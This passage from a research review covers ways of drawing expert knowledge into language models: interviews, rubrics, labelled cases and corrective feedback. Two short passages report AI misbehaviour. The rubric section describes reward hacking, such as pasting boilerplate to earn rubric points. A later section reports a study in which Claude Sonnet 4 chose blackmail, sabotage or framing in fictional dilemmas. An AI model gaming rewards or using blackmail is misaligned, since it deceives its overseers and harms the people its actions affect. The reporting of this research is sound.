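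In a structured interview, the engineer works through prepared questions and the expert explains the logic of a decision step by step. This method would suit the parts of the lawyer's practice that follow a checklist, but it depends on the engineer already knowing which topics matter.

In a think-aloud session, the expert says what they are thinking while they do the task. The lawyer might read a real agreement and remark, "This liability cap is low, but the insurance clause makes up for it." She might never have mentioned that link between the two clauses in answer to a general question.

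In the critical decision method, an interviewer asks an expert to recount a particular incident that called for judgment under pressure, then reconstructs the expert's reasoning. The lawyer could describe the time a summary missed a renewal deadline, what she noticed first, and what she now checks as a result.

Older expert systems needed experts' unwritten knowledge as formal rules, and much of it was lost in the conversion. A language model can work directly from a transcript of the expert talking. *Expert Mind* (Cervera, 2026) proposes recording retiring energy-industry engineers in interviews of 60 to 90 minutes and in think-aloud sessions. A language model would extract facts, decision criteria, warning signs and lessons from the transcripts, and the engineer would check each item before it entered a searchable store. Cervera reports no results yet and acknowledges that the system would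 capture less from experts who struggle to put their work into words.

Zou and Xu return to pairing a domain expert with a knowledge engineer. The two talk through one of the expert's decisions aloud, and software transcribes the recording. The transcript is then edited into written reasoning for training a language model, with the hesitations and changes of mind left in. The engineer works without a script, listening for gaps in the reasoning and deciding when to stop, because an expert would tend to stop as soon as the answer felt obvious.

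The engineer's strongest tool is a counterfactual probe, a question that changes one of the expert's unstated assumptions. If the lawyer leaves the warranty terms out of her summary, the engineer might ask, "Would you still leave them out if the goods were medical devices?" Her answer could reveal that she had assumed the goods were low-risk. Zou and Xu advise waiting for a natural pause and asking at most one such question per stretch of reasoning.

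They also argue that the questioner should know the field well enough to follow the expert, but not so well as to share the expert's assumptions. The expert gives a complete outsider an introductory lecture, while a close colleague doesn't notice the steps the expert leaves out. A language model has been trained on many contracts, so it may behave more like the colleague and fill each gap with the usual assumption.

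To test the protocol, Zou and Xu produced 20 pieces of reasoning about fiction writing through dialogue, and had the same expert write 20 alone on the same topics. Three language models rated them from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which:

| Quality | Dialogue | Writing alone | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness of the reasoning | 4.80 | 1.30 | < 0.001 |
| Completeness of the reasoning | 2.91 | 2.63 | 0.26 |
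| Unstated premises made explicit | 2.85 | 2.88 | 0.86 |
| Counterfactuals explored | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.10 |
| Information density | 3.02 | 4.07 | < 0.001 |

The large gain in naturalness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the raters scored visible hesitation and self-correction, which recorded speech contains and polished writing leaves out. An expert dictating alone might have scored nearly as well, but the experiment didn't test this. The dialogue made no difference on unstated premises, the measure closest to drawing out unwritten requirements. Zou and Xu suggest that their rating instructions may have missed a real effect, or that their expert already explains more than most when writing alone.

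The two authors were also the only pair tested, and they didn't train a model on the results. The dialogues for 20 samples took about three hours, or around nine minutes each. Because each dialogue involved two people, the total working time was about twice that.

### Leading questions and premature framing

Any questioner can steer an expert by suggesting an answer in the question. If the model asks, "Should I focus on liability and indemnities?", the lawyer may well truthfully say yes, because both matter. The summary then leaves out the change-of-ownership clause that she would have named if the model had asked what could go wrong for her client.

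To check whether being questioned changed people's preferences, Li and colleagues compared the test answers of participants whom GPT-4 had questioned with those of participants who had written their own instructions. They found no shift. This is evidence against strong effects, but the test could easily miss smaller ones. For moral reasoning, it compared 91 people with 30, so on a scenario that divides opinion evenly, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The test would probably have detected a bias across all 28 scenarios, but not one limited to two or three.

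The comparison also can't detect the lawyer's problem. The interview may not change her preferences or how she judges any test case, but the transcript would still misrepresent those preferences because it covers only what the model asked about.

There is better evidence that models settle on an interpretation too early. Choudhury and colleagues found that language models were overconfident in a few hypotheses from the start, even with prompts and settings meant to increase variety. In longer conversations, GPT-4o became more overconfident and contradicted earlier answers more often. If a model decides after one answer that the lawyer is preparing for a negotiation, it will keep asking about negotiating points, and each answer will seem to confirm the guess.

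Choudhury and colleagues' remedy is to ask the model for a varied batch of hypotheses, remove only those that the answers contradict, and give the rest equal weight. This worked well in 20 Questions, where each answer clearly rules out some hypotheses, but it is harder to apply when the lawyer says that liability is "usually" important. They also found that showing the model its current hypotheses while it wrote questions helped with definite targets, but worked less well when the hypotheses were complex and overlapped. In that case, the questions can fit the current hypotheses too closely.

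The wording and order of the questions can also help. Li and colleagues told GPT-4 that each new question should address a different aspect of the task. For articles, they also told it to favour breadth over depth and never to assume an answer was complete. An interviewer could begin with open questions and turn to yes-or-no questions once the lawyer has named the main topics herself. Multiple-choice questions need an "other" option, or the model's guesses become the only possible answers. Since a list of common mistakes improved GPT-4o's follow-up questions in requirements interviews, a warning about leading questions might lead a model to ask fewer of them.

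Zou and Xu recommend challenging the expert's framing by asking why they are looking at the problem this way and not another. They also allow the questioner to offer a deliberately wrong inference for the expert to correct. This is a leading question, and it works only if the expert objects. A confident partner in a law firm probably would, but a tired associate might let the error pass, and it would then enter the transcript as if she had approved it.

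The model can also use concrete cases to check its understanding without relying on the interview. After the questions, it could show the lawyer ten clauses from other agreements, select the ones it would include in a summary, and have her mark the mistakes. The participant who asked for ".com or co.uk" noticed the gap in that rule only after seeing an address that broke it. The clauses should come from real agreements where possible, because a model that has missed the issue of ownership is unlikely to invent a clause that tests it.

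## Do experts teach better by stating rules or by judging cases?

A lawyer states a rule when she explains what her summaries should contain, and judges cases when she marks the mistakes in ten clauses. The two often give different results, because some of an expert's knowledge is tacit. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people, for example, can pick out a friend in a crowd, but few could describe the friend's face well enough for a stranger to do it.

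The interviews and think-aloud sessions used to build expert systems depended on how well experts could put their reasoning into words. Cho, Funk and colleagues write in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) that the process also took so much labour that organisations could cover only a small part of their expertise, and that the result might be out of date before anyone used it.

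A language model can follow a standard written in ordinary prose, but it can also learn from cases an expert has judged, without a stated rule. A developer with three hours of an expert's time therefore has to decide which to ask for.

### Written criteria as rewards and tests

Experts' stated rules now reach language models mainly through rubrics. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with weights, by which a person or a model scores an output. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

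$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k, x, y),$$

where $c_k$ is a criterion, $w_k$ is its weight and $s$ is the answer's score on it, often just 1 or 0.

A consultant might write four criteria for scoring a discharge letter: it names the new drug and its dose (9 points), it gives the date of the follow-up appointment (6), a patient could understand it (3), and it reports a test that never took place (−10). A clear letter that gives the drug and dose but no appointment date earns 12 of the 18 available points, or 2 if it also invents a blood test. Unlike a choice between two letters, these scores show which properties mattered.

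Professionals have written such criteria on a large scale. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 legal and financial professionals, who produced 1,100 tasks and 19,356 weighted criteria, about 18 per task. They report that HealthBench, a medical counterpart, has 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that 262 physicians worked on HealthBench.

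Writing a rubric is demanding for an expert, as the instructions for PRBench show. Each criterion had to test one thing and have a yes-or-no answer on which most readers would agree. Together, the criteria had to cover every aspect of a perfect answer. Independent experts later accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid, but they judged each one separately, which can make a wrong criterion easier to spot than a missing one.

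Experts agreed less on how to apply the criteria. When two of them marked which criteria GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had met on 101 tasks, their Cohen's kappa was 0.59. Splitting a standard into yes-or-no questions therefore doesn't remove the need for judgment. Two of the three model judges tested, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, agreed with the experts at an average kappa of 0.60, so a model can apply a lawyer's rubric about as consistently as a second lawyer can.

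Rubrics are also expensive. For *LexRubric* (2026), a set of open-ended legal tasks, each expert earned between \$44.10 and \$73.50 per task for a reference answer and a rubric. Three experts worked on every task in turn, so each task cost between \$132 and \$221. Developers who need thousands of rubrics for training often have a model write them instead. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o to turn reference answers in medicine and science into rubrics of 7 to 20 items.

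Having models write the criteria saves expert effort but lowers quality. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites one benchmark on which replacing model-written criteria with experts' criteria raised the accuracy of model judges by about 27%. On another benchmark, models inflated scores when they graded with rubrics they had written themselves.

In one small training run, *Autorubric* (2026) used expert-curated criteria as the reward for a Qwen model with four billion parameters. The average score on 81 held-out prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The higher score comes from the best of ten checkpoints, chosen on the same 81 prompts, so it probably overstates the gain.

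A model trained on a rubric can also learn to exploit whatever the rubric leaves out. If the consultant adds 4 points for mentioning drug interactions, the model may learn to paste a standard paragraph about interactions into every letter. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* treats a written rubric as one estimate of the criteria that matter, and describes such reward hacking as overfitting to a brittle estimate. There is more room for reward hacking when experts can put less of their standard into words.

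### Criteria that change during grading

Experts may not have a complete set of criteria before they see any outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine software practitioners using a tool called EvalGen to evaluate a language model whose task was to extract named entities, such as companies, from tweets. Participants chose criteria, graded outputs as good or bad, and then saw how well automatic checks matched their grades.

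Participants' criteria changed as they graded outputs, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. They needed criteria to grade, but they also had to grade outputs to find out what their criteria were. Some added a criterion after seeing a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Two participants started with the rule that every extracted entity had to be a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

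Drift in criteria also affects the grades. One participant twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier grades, without believing it was bad. Several participants went back and changed their earlier grades. A dataset that records each judgment once, as RLHF datasets usually do, would mix judgments made under different criteria.

Similar changes appear in later work. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), a participant scoring medical cases had a criterion for blood loss and added one for age after noticing that the same loss is more serious in a child. *iRULER* (2026) had people apply their own rubrics to real pieces of writing, which exposed logical flaws in the rubrics.

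The age criterion was almost certainly part of that participant's standard all along, and a case brought it to mind. The change from "all" to "most" proper nouns is harder to interpret. The participants may have realised that their rule was too strict, or they may have lowered it to what the model could manage. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises this doubt after a study with domain experts and lay users. Some themes became less common in their criteria once they had seen outputs, perhaps because the concrete examples narrowed their attention. A rubric shaped by a weak model's outputs may be too lenient for a better model and may not cover mistakes that only the better model makes.

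### Disputed cases in tutoring transcripts

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison between judging cases and stating rules. Two education experts had spent six months on a codebook, a written guide to labelling what tutors do in online mathematics lessons, with 29 labels such as "giving a hint" and "praising outcomes". The experts met every week to label transcripts, settle disagreements and revise the guide.

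He and colleagues took the earliest version of the codebook and had six language models from different companies use it to label 6,595 new remarks by tutors. They then measured how much the models disagreed about each remark:

$$D = \frac{-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c}{\log_2 6},$$

where $p_c$ is the share of models that chose label $c$. If three models choose one label and three another, $D$ is 0.39. If the votes split evenly among three labels, it is 0.61, and if all six models differ, it is 1. This is query by committee, with the disagreement pointing to passages where the codebook may be unclear.

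The two experts then gave feedback on the disputed material in three ways:

- They edited changes to the codebook that a model had proposed.
- They answered written questions about the rules, such as how to tell one label from a similar one, without seeing the transcripts.
- They labelled 60 disputed remarks each and gave a reason for every label, without seeing the models' votes.

After the experts answered the questions or labelled the remarks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used their input to revise the codebook. To test each version, the six models used it to label 4,032 other remarks, for which the experts had agreed on labels during the six months.

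| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Initial version | – | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model alone | None | 53.1% |
| Experts edited the model's proposals | 0.9 hours | 52.0% or 53.7% |
| Experts answered questions about rules | 3.0 hours | 55.2% to 60.5% |
| Experts labelled disputed cases with reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own version after six months | About 300 hours | 57.8% |

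The ranges cover different ways of using the same feedback. The fairest comparison for the 64.9% from labelled cases is 60.5%, the best result from answering questions. GPT-5.6 Sol could revise 25 labels in that version, about as many as the 24 it revised from the labelled cases, but only 12 in the other question-based versions. The 300 hours are the experts' own rough estimate for the whole project, including the test labels.

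Labelling helped most where the models had disagreed most. For the ten most disputed labels, the F1 score rose from 0.30 with the initial codebook to 0.57 with labelling. It reached 0.53 with the best use of the questions and 0.43 with the experts' final version of the codebook.

The experts also found labelling easier, rating its mental effort at 3.5 out of 7, compared with 7 for answering questions. However, they gave the questions the top rating for bringing up distinctions they hadn't considered. Asking experts about rules may therefore help their own thinking even if it produces a less accurate codebook.

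These results don't show that three hours can replace six months. The experts gave their feedback after the six months were over, so they could draw on what they had learned. They also all completed the three tasks in the same order, with labelling last, so they may have benefited from practice.

The comparison with the experts' own codebook may also partly reflect wording, because GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the winning version and language models applied it, so its wording may have suited them. If GPT-5.6 Sol had also rewritten the experts' final version, the comparison would have shown how much the wording mattered. Accuracy didn't rise when GPT-5.6 Sol revised the initial codebook on its own, so wording is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

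The clearest negative result is that the codebook hardly improved when experts edited proposals that a model had written without their help. The model had no information about which side of a disputed boundary the experts would choose, and reviewing its guesses apparently didn't lead the experts to supply it. But editing took less than a third of the time, so the methods weren't compared at equal effort.

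### Stated criteria in business-proposal scoring

Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce individual experts' judgments in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*. Three language technology researchers and six people from the IT industry had scored patent-based business proposals on six qualities, such as technical validity and innovativeness. The experts later filled in a questionnaire about their professional background and how they scored each quality. They also scored several example proposals and explained their scores.

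Lin and colleagues adapted Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, to each expert. They put scored examples in the prompt, fine-tuned the model on them, or used AlphaEdit, a method that makes targeted changes to a model's weights. AlphaEdit also used a few of the expert's examples, along with different parts of the questionnaire. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly. Averaged over the nine experts, the results were:

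| Information and method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No information about the expert | 16.1% |
| Scored examples in the prompt | 27.1% |
| Fine-tuning on scored examples | 33.3% |
| AlphaEdit with the expert's background | 29.4% |
| AlphaEdit with background and stated criteria | 26.3% |
| AlphaEdit with background, criteria and explained examples | 24.3% |

Compared with giving background alone, adding the stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, raised it for one and made no difference for one. When the explained examples were added too, accuracy was still lower than with background alone for seven of the nine. Scored examples without explanations worked reasonably well, especially with fine-tuning.

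Lin and colleagues suggest that experts score partly by tacit knowledge, so their stated rules leave out some of what they do. They also note that the experts filled in the questionnaire after the original scoring, so the criteria they gave may be rationalisations. The experts rescored some of the proposals about three months after the first round and gave the same score in only 37.5% of cases, with the rest moving by one point. All the reported shares are multiples of one eighth, so the sample may have been as small as eight.

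Accuracy fell for seven of nine experts when the criteria were added, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem. If the criteria had no real effect, a split at least as uneven as seven falls and one rise would still occur about 7% of the time. Most of the falls were also small, and only one was more than five points. One expert's starting accuracy of 2.33% is what a single correct answer out of 43 would give, so a change of two or three points might be one or two predictions.

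Model editing may also have been a poor way to use written criteria. Its developers have mostly used it to change single facts, such as who holds an office, and a scoring standard is quite different. Putting the criteria in a strong model's prompt would be more natural, but Lin and colleagues didn't try that.

The scoring scale may have caused some of the difficulty. Across experts and numbers of edits, accuracy averaged 36% for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness. Random guessing would beat 4% on any scale with fewer than 25 points, so the model must have consistently scored too high or too low. A few scored examples can show how an expert uses a scale, while a sentence like "I reward ideas that are new to the market" doesn't.

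Lin and colleagues explain the differences between qualities by how much outside knowledge each one requires. Market size fits this explanation poorly, because the model predicted it almost as well as technical validity, even though they initially list it among the qualities that often depend on outside knowledge.

### Guidance inferred from expert tutors' replies

Cho and colleagues compared what experts say about their work with what a model infers from examples of it. They used 700 excerpts from online mathematics lessons, taken from an earlier project, each ending with a pupil's mistake. Novice tutors had replied to the mistakes at the time, and expert teachers had later written the replies they would have given.

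The earlier project had also interviewed four expert tutors and condensed their reasoning into three steps. A tutor works out the type of error, chooses a strategy and identifies the intention behind it. Each step has a list of options, such as "provide a hint" or "ask a question".

Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of the excerpts, with the novices' and experts' replies, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. It produced guidance such as "Acknowledge the Student's Effort" and "Ask Probing Questions". For comparison, they had it write two other versions of the guidance, one without seeing any excerpts and one from the excerpts but in exactly three steps.

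They tested the guidance twice. First, GPT-4o used it to write replies to 122 new mistakes. Then 456 people with no experience tutoring mathematics wrote replies, most of them after reading one of the sets of guidance. GPT-4o rated all the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. It also rated its own replies for sounding human. The table shows how much guidance improved the model's average rating and how far the novices' ratings remained below the experts'.

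| Guidance | Gain in the model's replies | Novices' gap to experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Model's steps, no excerpts | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Model's steps from excerpts, exactly three | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Model's steps from excerpts, any number | 0.72 | −0.09 |

The guidance inferred from the experts' replies, with no limit on the number of steps, beat the steps from the interviews in both tests. When GPT-4o was given no excerpts, its guidance did about as well as the steps from the interviews, so the replies contributed something. The benefit for novices appeared only when the model could also choose its own structure.

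Novices with the inferred guidance wrote more caring replies than those with the interview steps, but not significantly more useful ones. Those with the inferred guidance were told to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of their replies opened with something like "Good try". In the interview steps, encouragement was one option in a long list. The experts had therefore mentioned it, but not in a form that novices would readily act on. The problem seems more likely to have been poor presentation than an inability to put the knowledge into words.

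When Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o generic tips from two university websites on correcting students, its replies were rated about as highly overall as with the inferred guidance. The inferred guidance made the replies 0.4 to 0.6 points more useful, while the generic tips did at least as well on caring. This gain in usefulness is better evidence that the inferred guidance contains knowledge specific to mathematics tutoring than the comparison with the interviews is. Cho and colleagues didn't try the generic tips with novices.

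Another limitation is that these results rest on ratings, and nobody measured whether pupils learned more. GPT-4o scored the replies it wrote without guidance about as highly as the experts' replies, which suggests that the scale misses some of what makes the experts good. As a check, eight people with tutoring experience rated 40 of the replies, and their rankings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness. The main results held when xAI's Grok did the rating and when newer Claude models carried out the whole first test, but an older, weaker Claude model gained nothing from the guidance.

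### Why reasons helped in one study and not in another

In all three studies, experts' responses to particular cases were more useful than their general statements. In both tutoring studies, however, the experts supplied the cases and a language model used them to write rules that other models or novices could follow. This division of labour suits tacit knowledge, because experts only have to do what they are good at. It also produces a document that the experts can read and correct, which fine-tuning on examples doesn't.

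The studies' results seem to conflict on whether reasons help. He and colleagues got their best result when experts gave reasons with their labels, while accuracy in Lin and colleagues' study fell when they added explanations. But He and colleagues never tested labels without reasons, so the labels may have produced most of the gain. Labelling 120 well-chosen cases would probably have improved the codebook even if the experts had explained none of them.

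If the reasons did help, several differences between the studies could explain why. The education experts wrote each reason while they were deciding on a label, whereas the business experts described their criteria after the original scoring. GPT-5.6 Sol could compare reasons across many cases and discard what didn't fit. Llama 3.1 8B is a much weaker model, and AlphaEdit had to build the explanations into the model's weights.

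Another difference is that the two education experts had spent months agreeing on shared definitions, which gave them practice explaining the boundaries between labels, whereas each business expert applied a personal standard that they had never had to defend to a colleague. Stated reasons may be more reliable in professions whose members regularly justify their decisions to one another, as judges and pathologists do, but none of these studies tested that.

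The evidence comes from few people. He et al. had two experts, Lin et al. had nine, and the three-step guidance is based on interviews with four tutors. Two of the three studies are about mathematics tutoring, where a tutor's reply shows much of the skill involved. A model has nothing comparable to learn from when a tax adviser decides not to raise an issue.

### Principles for unfamiliar cases

Each of these studies tested its method on cases much like those the experts had judged. Rules may be more useful when a model is applied to new kinds of cases, because a set of judged cases usually fits several rules. If a lawyer happens to mark up only supply agreements for medical devices, her corrections won't show which ones apply only to medical devices unless she also states the rules behind them.

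Research on training models to behave ethically supports this. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The model did so in 22% of cases. Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the training responses also included reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

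A different dataset, in which users faced the dilemma and the assistant gave reasoned advice, matched the best result from the similar dilemmas with 3 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) instead of about 85 million. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. The most important step in preparing this data was having Claude rewrite each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%.

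Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show in *Model Spec Midtraining* that principles can determine what a model learns from cases. They trained models on documents discussing a set of principles before fine-tuning them on examples of good behaviour. Two models fine-tuned on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which principles they had learned first.

In these experiments, Anthropic had already written down the principles it wanted, and a capable model could produce any number of explanations from them. With a radiologist or a tax lawyer, the hard part is getting an accurate statement of the principles. A model may also apply a wrong principle as widely as a right one. The GATE participant's ".com or co.uk" rule for email addresses would have rejected every address ending in ".edu". An expert's stated principles are therefore safer to train on after the expert has tested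 them on new cases, including some unlike those that prompted them.

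## What can a model learn from an expert's corrections during ordinary work?

Answering questions, writing rubrics and labelling cases all take experts away from their jobs, but correcting a draft is often part of the job. A consultant who has a model draft her discharge letters must fix its mistakes before she signs them, and each fix contains information about her standard. Interactive teaching uses that information in a loop:

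1. The model drafts a letter.
2. The consultant corrects it, comments on it or takes over.
3. Software turns her response into a lesson, either by saving it or by training the model on it.
4. The model drafts the next letter, which tests the lesson.

If she has to move the follow-up date to the top of the next letter as well, the model either missed the lesson or applied it too narrowly. Her responses can take several forms, and each contains something that a choice between two finished letters leaves out:

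| Response | Example | What it adds to a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | She writes the whole letter | A complete output that she accepts |
| Intervention | She takes over halfway through | Where the draft went wrong and how to recover |
| Evaluative feedback | "Good", or a score | Whether the draft was better or worse than she expected |
| Comparative remark | "Shorter" | The direction of the change she wants |
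| Edit | She replaces "soon" with "on 14 May" | The exact place, and wording she prefers |
| Explanation, spoken or written | "GPs need a date so they can book transport" | The reason, which may apply to other letters |

A remark like "shorter" is called comparative language feedback because it compares the draft with one that doesn't exist yet. Unlike a choice between two letters, it shows which property to change and in which direction, though not by how much. *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) uses the same kind of signal to train controllers. The teacher indicates only whether an action should be larger or smaller, and a correction to one part of the action leaves the others unchanged.

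### Why copying demonstrations can fail

A demonstration covers the whole task, but only the situations an expert gets into. A model that learns to steer by copying a good driver gets thousands of examples from the middle of the road and almost none from the edge. When it drifts, it has few examples of how to get back, so it is likely to make another mistake. A model that processes an insurance claim step by step can run into the same problem after entering one wrong date.

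Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, address this with DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the model learns to copy her.
2. The model performs the task itself, and software records every situation it reaches.
3. The expert says what she would have done in each of those situations.
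4. The software adds her answers to all the earlier data, retrains the model and returns to step 2.

Suppose a copying model makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations the expert's demonstrations cover. Over a task of $T$ steps, its cost can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\varepsilon$. If the model instead has error rate $\varepsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself, the limit is $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the task if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

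With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, $T^2\varepsilon$ is 100, so a copying model could get every step wrong. Ross and colleagues also cite a less extreme example, in which each output depends on the previous one. A slip makes every later output wrong until another slip happens to reverse it, and the expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac{1}{2}.$$

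For a 1% error rate and $u = 1$, the numbers of mistakes are:

| Steps | Upper limit when copying | Example when copying | Upper limit with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 29 | 1 |

A task ten times as long produces about 55 times as many mistakes in the example, but raises the limit with correction only tenfold.

The comparison depends on several assumptions. The 1% in the last column is an error rate on the situations the model itself gets into, which are more varied, and it may be harder to reach. The value $u = 1$ holds if the cost counts disagreements with the expert. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the limit returns to 100. DAgger's guarantee also adds a constant. For a finite number of runs, the proof needs on the order of $u^2T^2$ rounds of correction, or 10,000 in this example, although Ross and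 colleagues think a finer analysis could bring this closer to 100. Neither number is realistic for a professional who would have to judge 100 steps in every round.

Copying demonstrations doesn't have to fail this way. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that errors can grow linearly if the model uses the same parameters at every step and trains with the logarithmic loss, as language models usually do. The proof also assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and that the model can represent her behaviour exactly. Under these conditions, correcting the model in states it reaches itself has no general advantage over copying.

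Human experts are less consistent than that, as the repeated scoring of business proposals showed. Foster and colleagues show that when an expert's behaviour varies, quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, though not in tasks where mistakes are easy to recover from. They also think interactive correction probably helps in practice for reasons the theory doesn't yet capture, such as exploration. The safest argument for correcting a model's own drafts is therefore that the drafts contain mistakes an expert would never demonstrate.

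### Who decides when to intervene

In DAgger, the expert gives the correct action for every situation the model reaches. Active versions reduce the expert's work by requesting the action in only some situations, as *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains. One active version, ThriftyDAgger, requests help when several copies of the model produce different actions or when it estimates that the task is likely to fail. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, contrasts such requests with HG-DAgger, in which the expert watches and decides when to take control.

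*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that experts find it hard to give good corrections when control keeps switching between them and the model. HG-DAgger avoids much of this difficulty because the expert keeps control until the situation is safe again. Editing a letter is similar because the consultant decides what to change. But the model learns only from mistakes she notices. If she leaves a sentence alone, she may approve of it or may have missed the problem.

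### Why feedback depends on what the learner currently does

Praise and criticism are quick to give, but their meaning changes as the learner improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues showed this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) by asking online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a target quickly without crossing forbidden squares. After each step, the workers gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward).

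In the final run, every participant saw the dog take the same detour, which avoided the forbidden squares but wasn't the shortest route. Participants who had seen the dog walk straight through the forbidden squares gave the first step of the detour an average of +9.8. Those who had seen the detour gave it −18.3, and those who had seen the shortest route gave it −10.8. The step and the goal were the same for everyone, so the difference came from the dog's earlier behavior.

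MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the advantage function:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s).$$

$Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected result of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then continuing as usual, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected result of the model's usual behaviour in $s$. Suppose a draft letter is worth 6 to the consultant. If the model usually writes letters worth 2, the draft has an advantage of 6 − 2 = +4 and she praises it. If the model usually writes letters worth 9, the same draft has an advantage of 6 − 9 = −3 and she complains. Once its letters are reliably worth 9, their advantage is 0 and she stops commenting.

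TAMER, an earlier method, treats each piece of feedback as an example of a fixed reward for an action, then picks the action with the highest predicted reward. This can make a learner forget what it has learned. MacGlashan and colleagues used many quick rewards to teach a robot to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they gave it a single reward, it moved forward. That reward was smaller than the earlier total, so TAMER lowered the predicted reward for staying still below the one for moving forward.

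Their own method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the feedback $f$ to change the learner's behaviour directly:

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\, f\,\nabla_{\theta}\log\pi_{\theta}(a\mid s),$$

where $\theta$ are the learner's parameters and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Any positive feedback makes the action more likely, and no feedback leaves it unchanged. A robot trained with COACH learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each, while TAMER failed on the two that combined simpler skills. However, the only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how the algorithm worked.

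This means the consultant's letter scores from January and June aren't comparable, even if her standard hasn't changed. Comparing two drafts for the same patient at the same time avoids this problem, because $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the same for both and cancels out, leaving only the difference in their quality. Software that uses her scores should record which version of the model wrote each letter and shouldn't pool old and new scores as if they measured the same thing.

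### Inferring a preference from an edit

Edits show what the consultant changed but usually not why. If she turns three paragraphs into bullet points, she may prefer bullet points everywhere or only in letters to GPs. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, proposed a framework called PRELUDE, in which a language model describes the preference behind a person's edits in words. Their algorithm for it, CIPHER, works as follows:

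1. It finds the past documents most similar to the new one and retrieves the preferences it inferred from them.
2. It combines these into one description and adds that to the prompt for the new draft.
3. The user edits the draft.
4. If the edits are small, it saves the description it used. If they are larger, it asks the language model what preference would explain them and saves the answer.

The goal is to reduce total editing over time, measured by the number of tokens a user inserts, deletes or replaces. In the tests, GPT-4 played a user with a different preference for each type of document, such as bullet points for encyclopedia articles and a question-and-answer format for film reviews. CIPHER didn't know the type. The table shows total edits over 200 documents:

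| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for all documents, updated every round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits in the prompt | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER with five retrieved preferences | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| User's true preference in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by about a third for summaries and two-thirds for emails. With a different measure of document similarity, the reduction for emails reached 73%, but the user still made about five times as many edits as when the model was given the true preference. Three people also edited a small set of summaries, following preferences the researchers gave them rather than their own. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with the true preference.

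The number of changed tokens is also a poor measure of importance. If the consultant changes "5 mg" to "50 mg", the edit is tiny but may prevent serious harm. CIPHER could treat it as approval, depending on its threshold. For professional work, a better measure would give more weight to changes in doses, dates and names than to changes in style.

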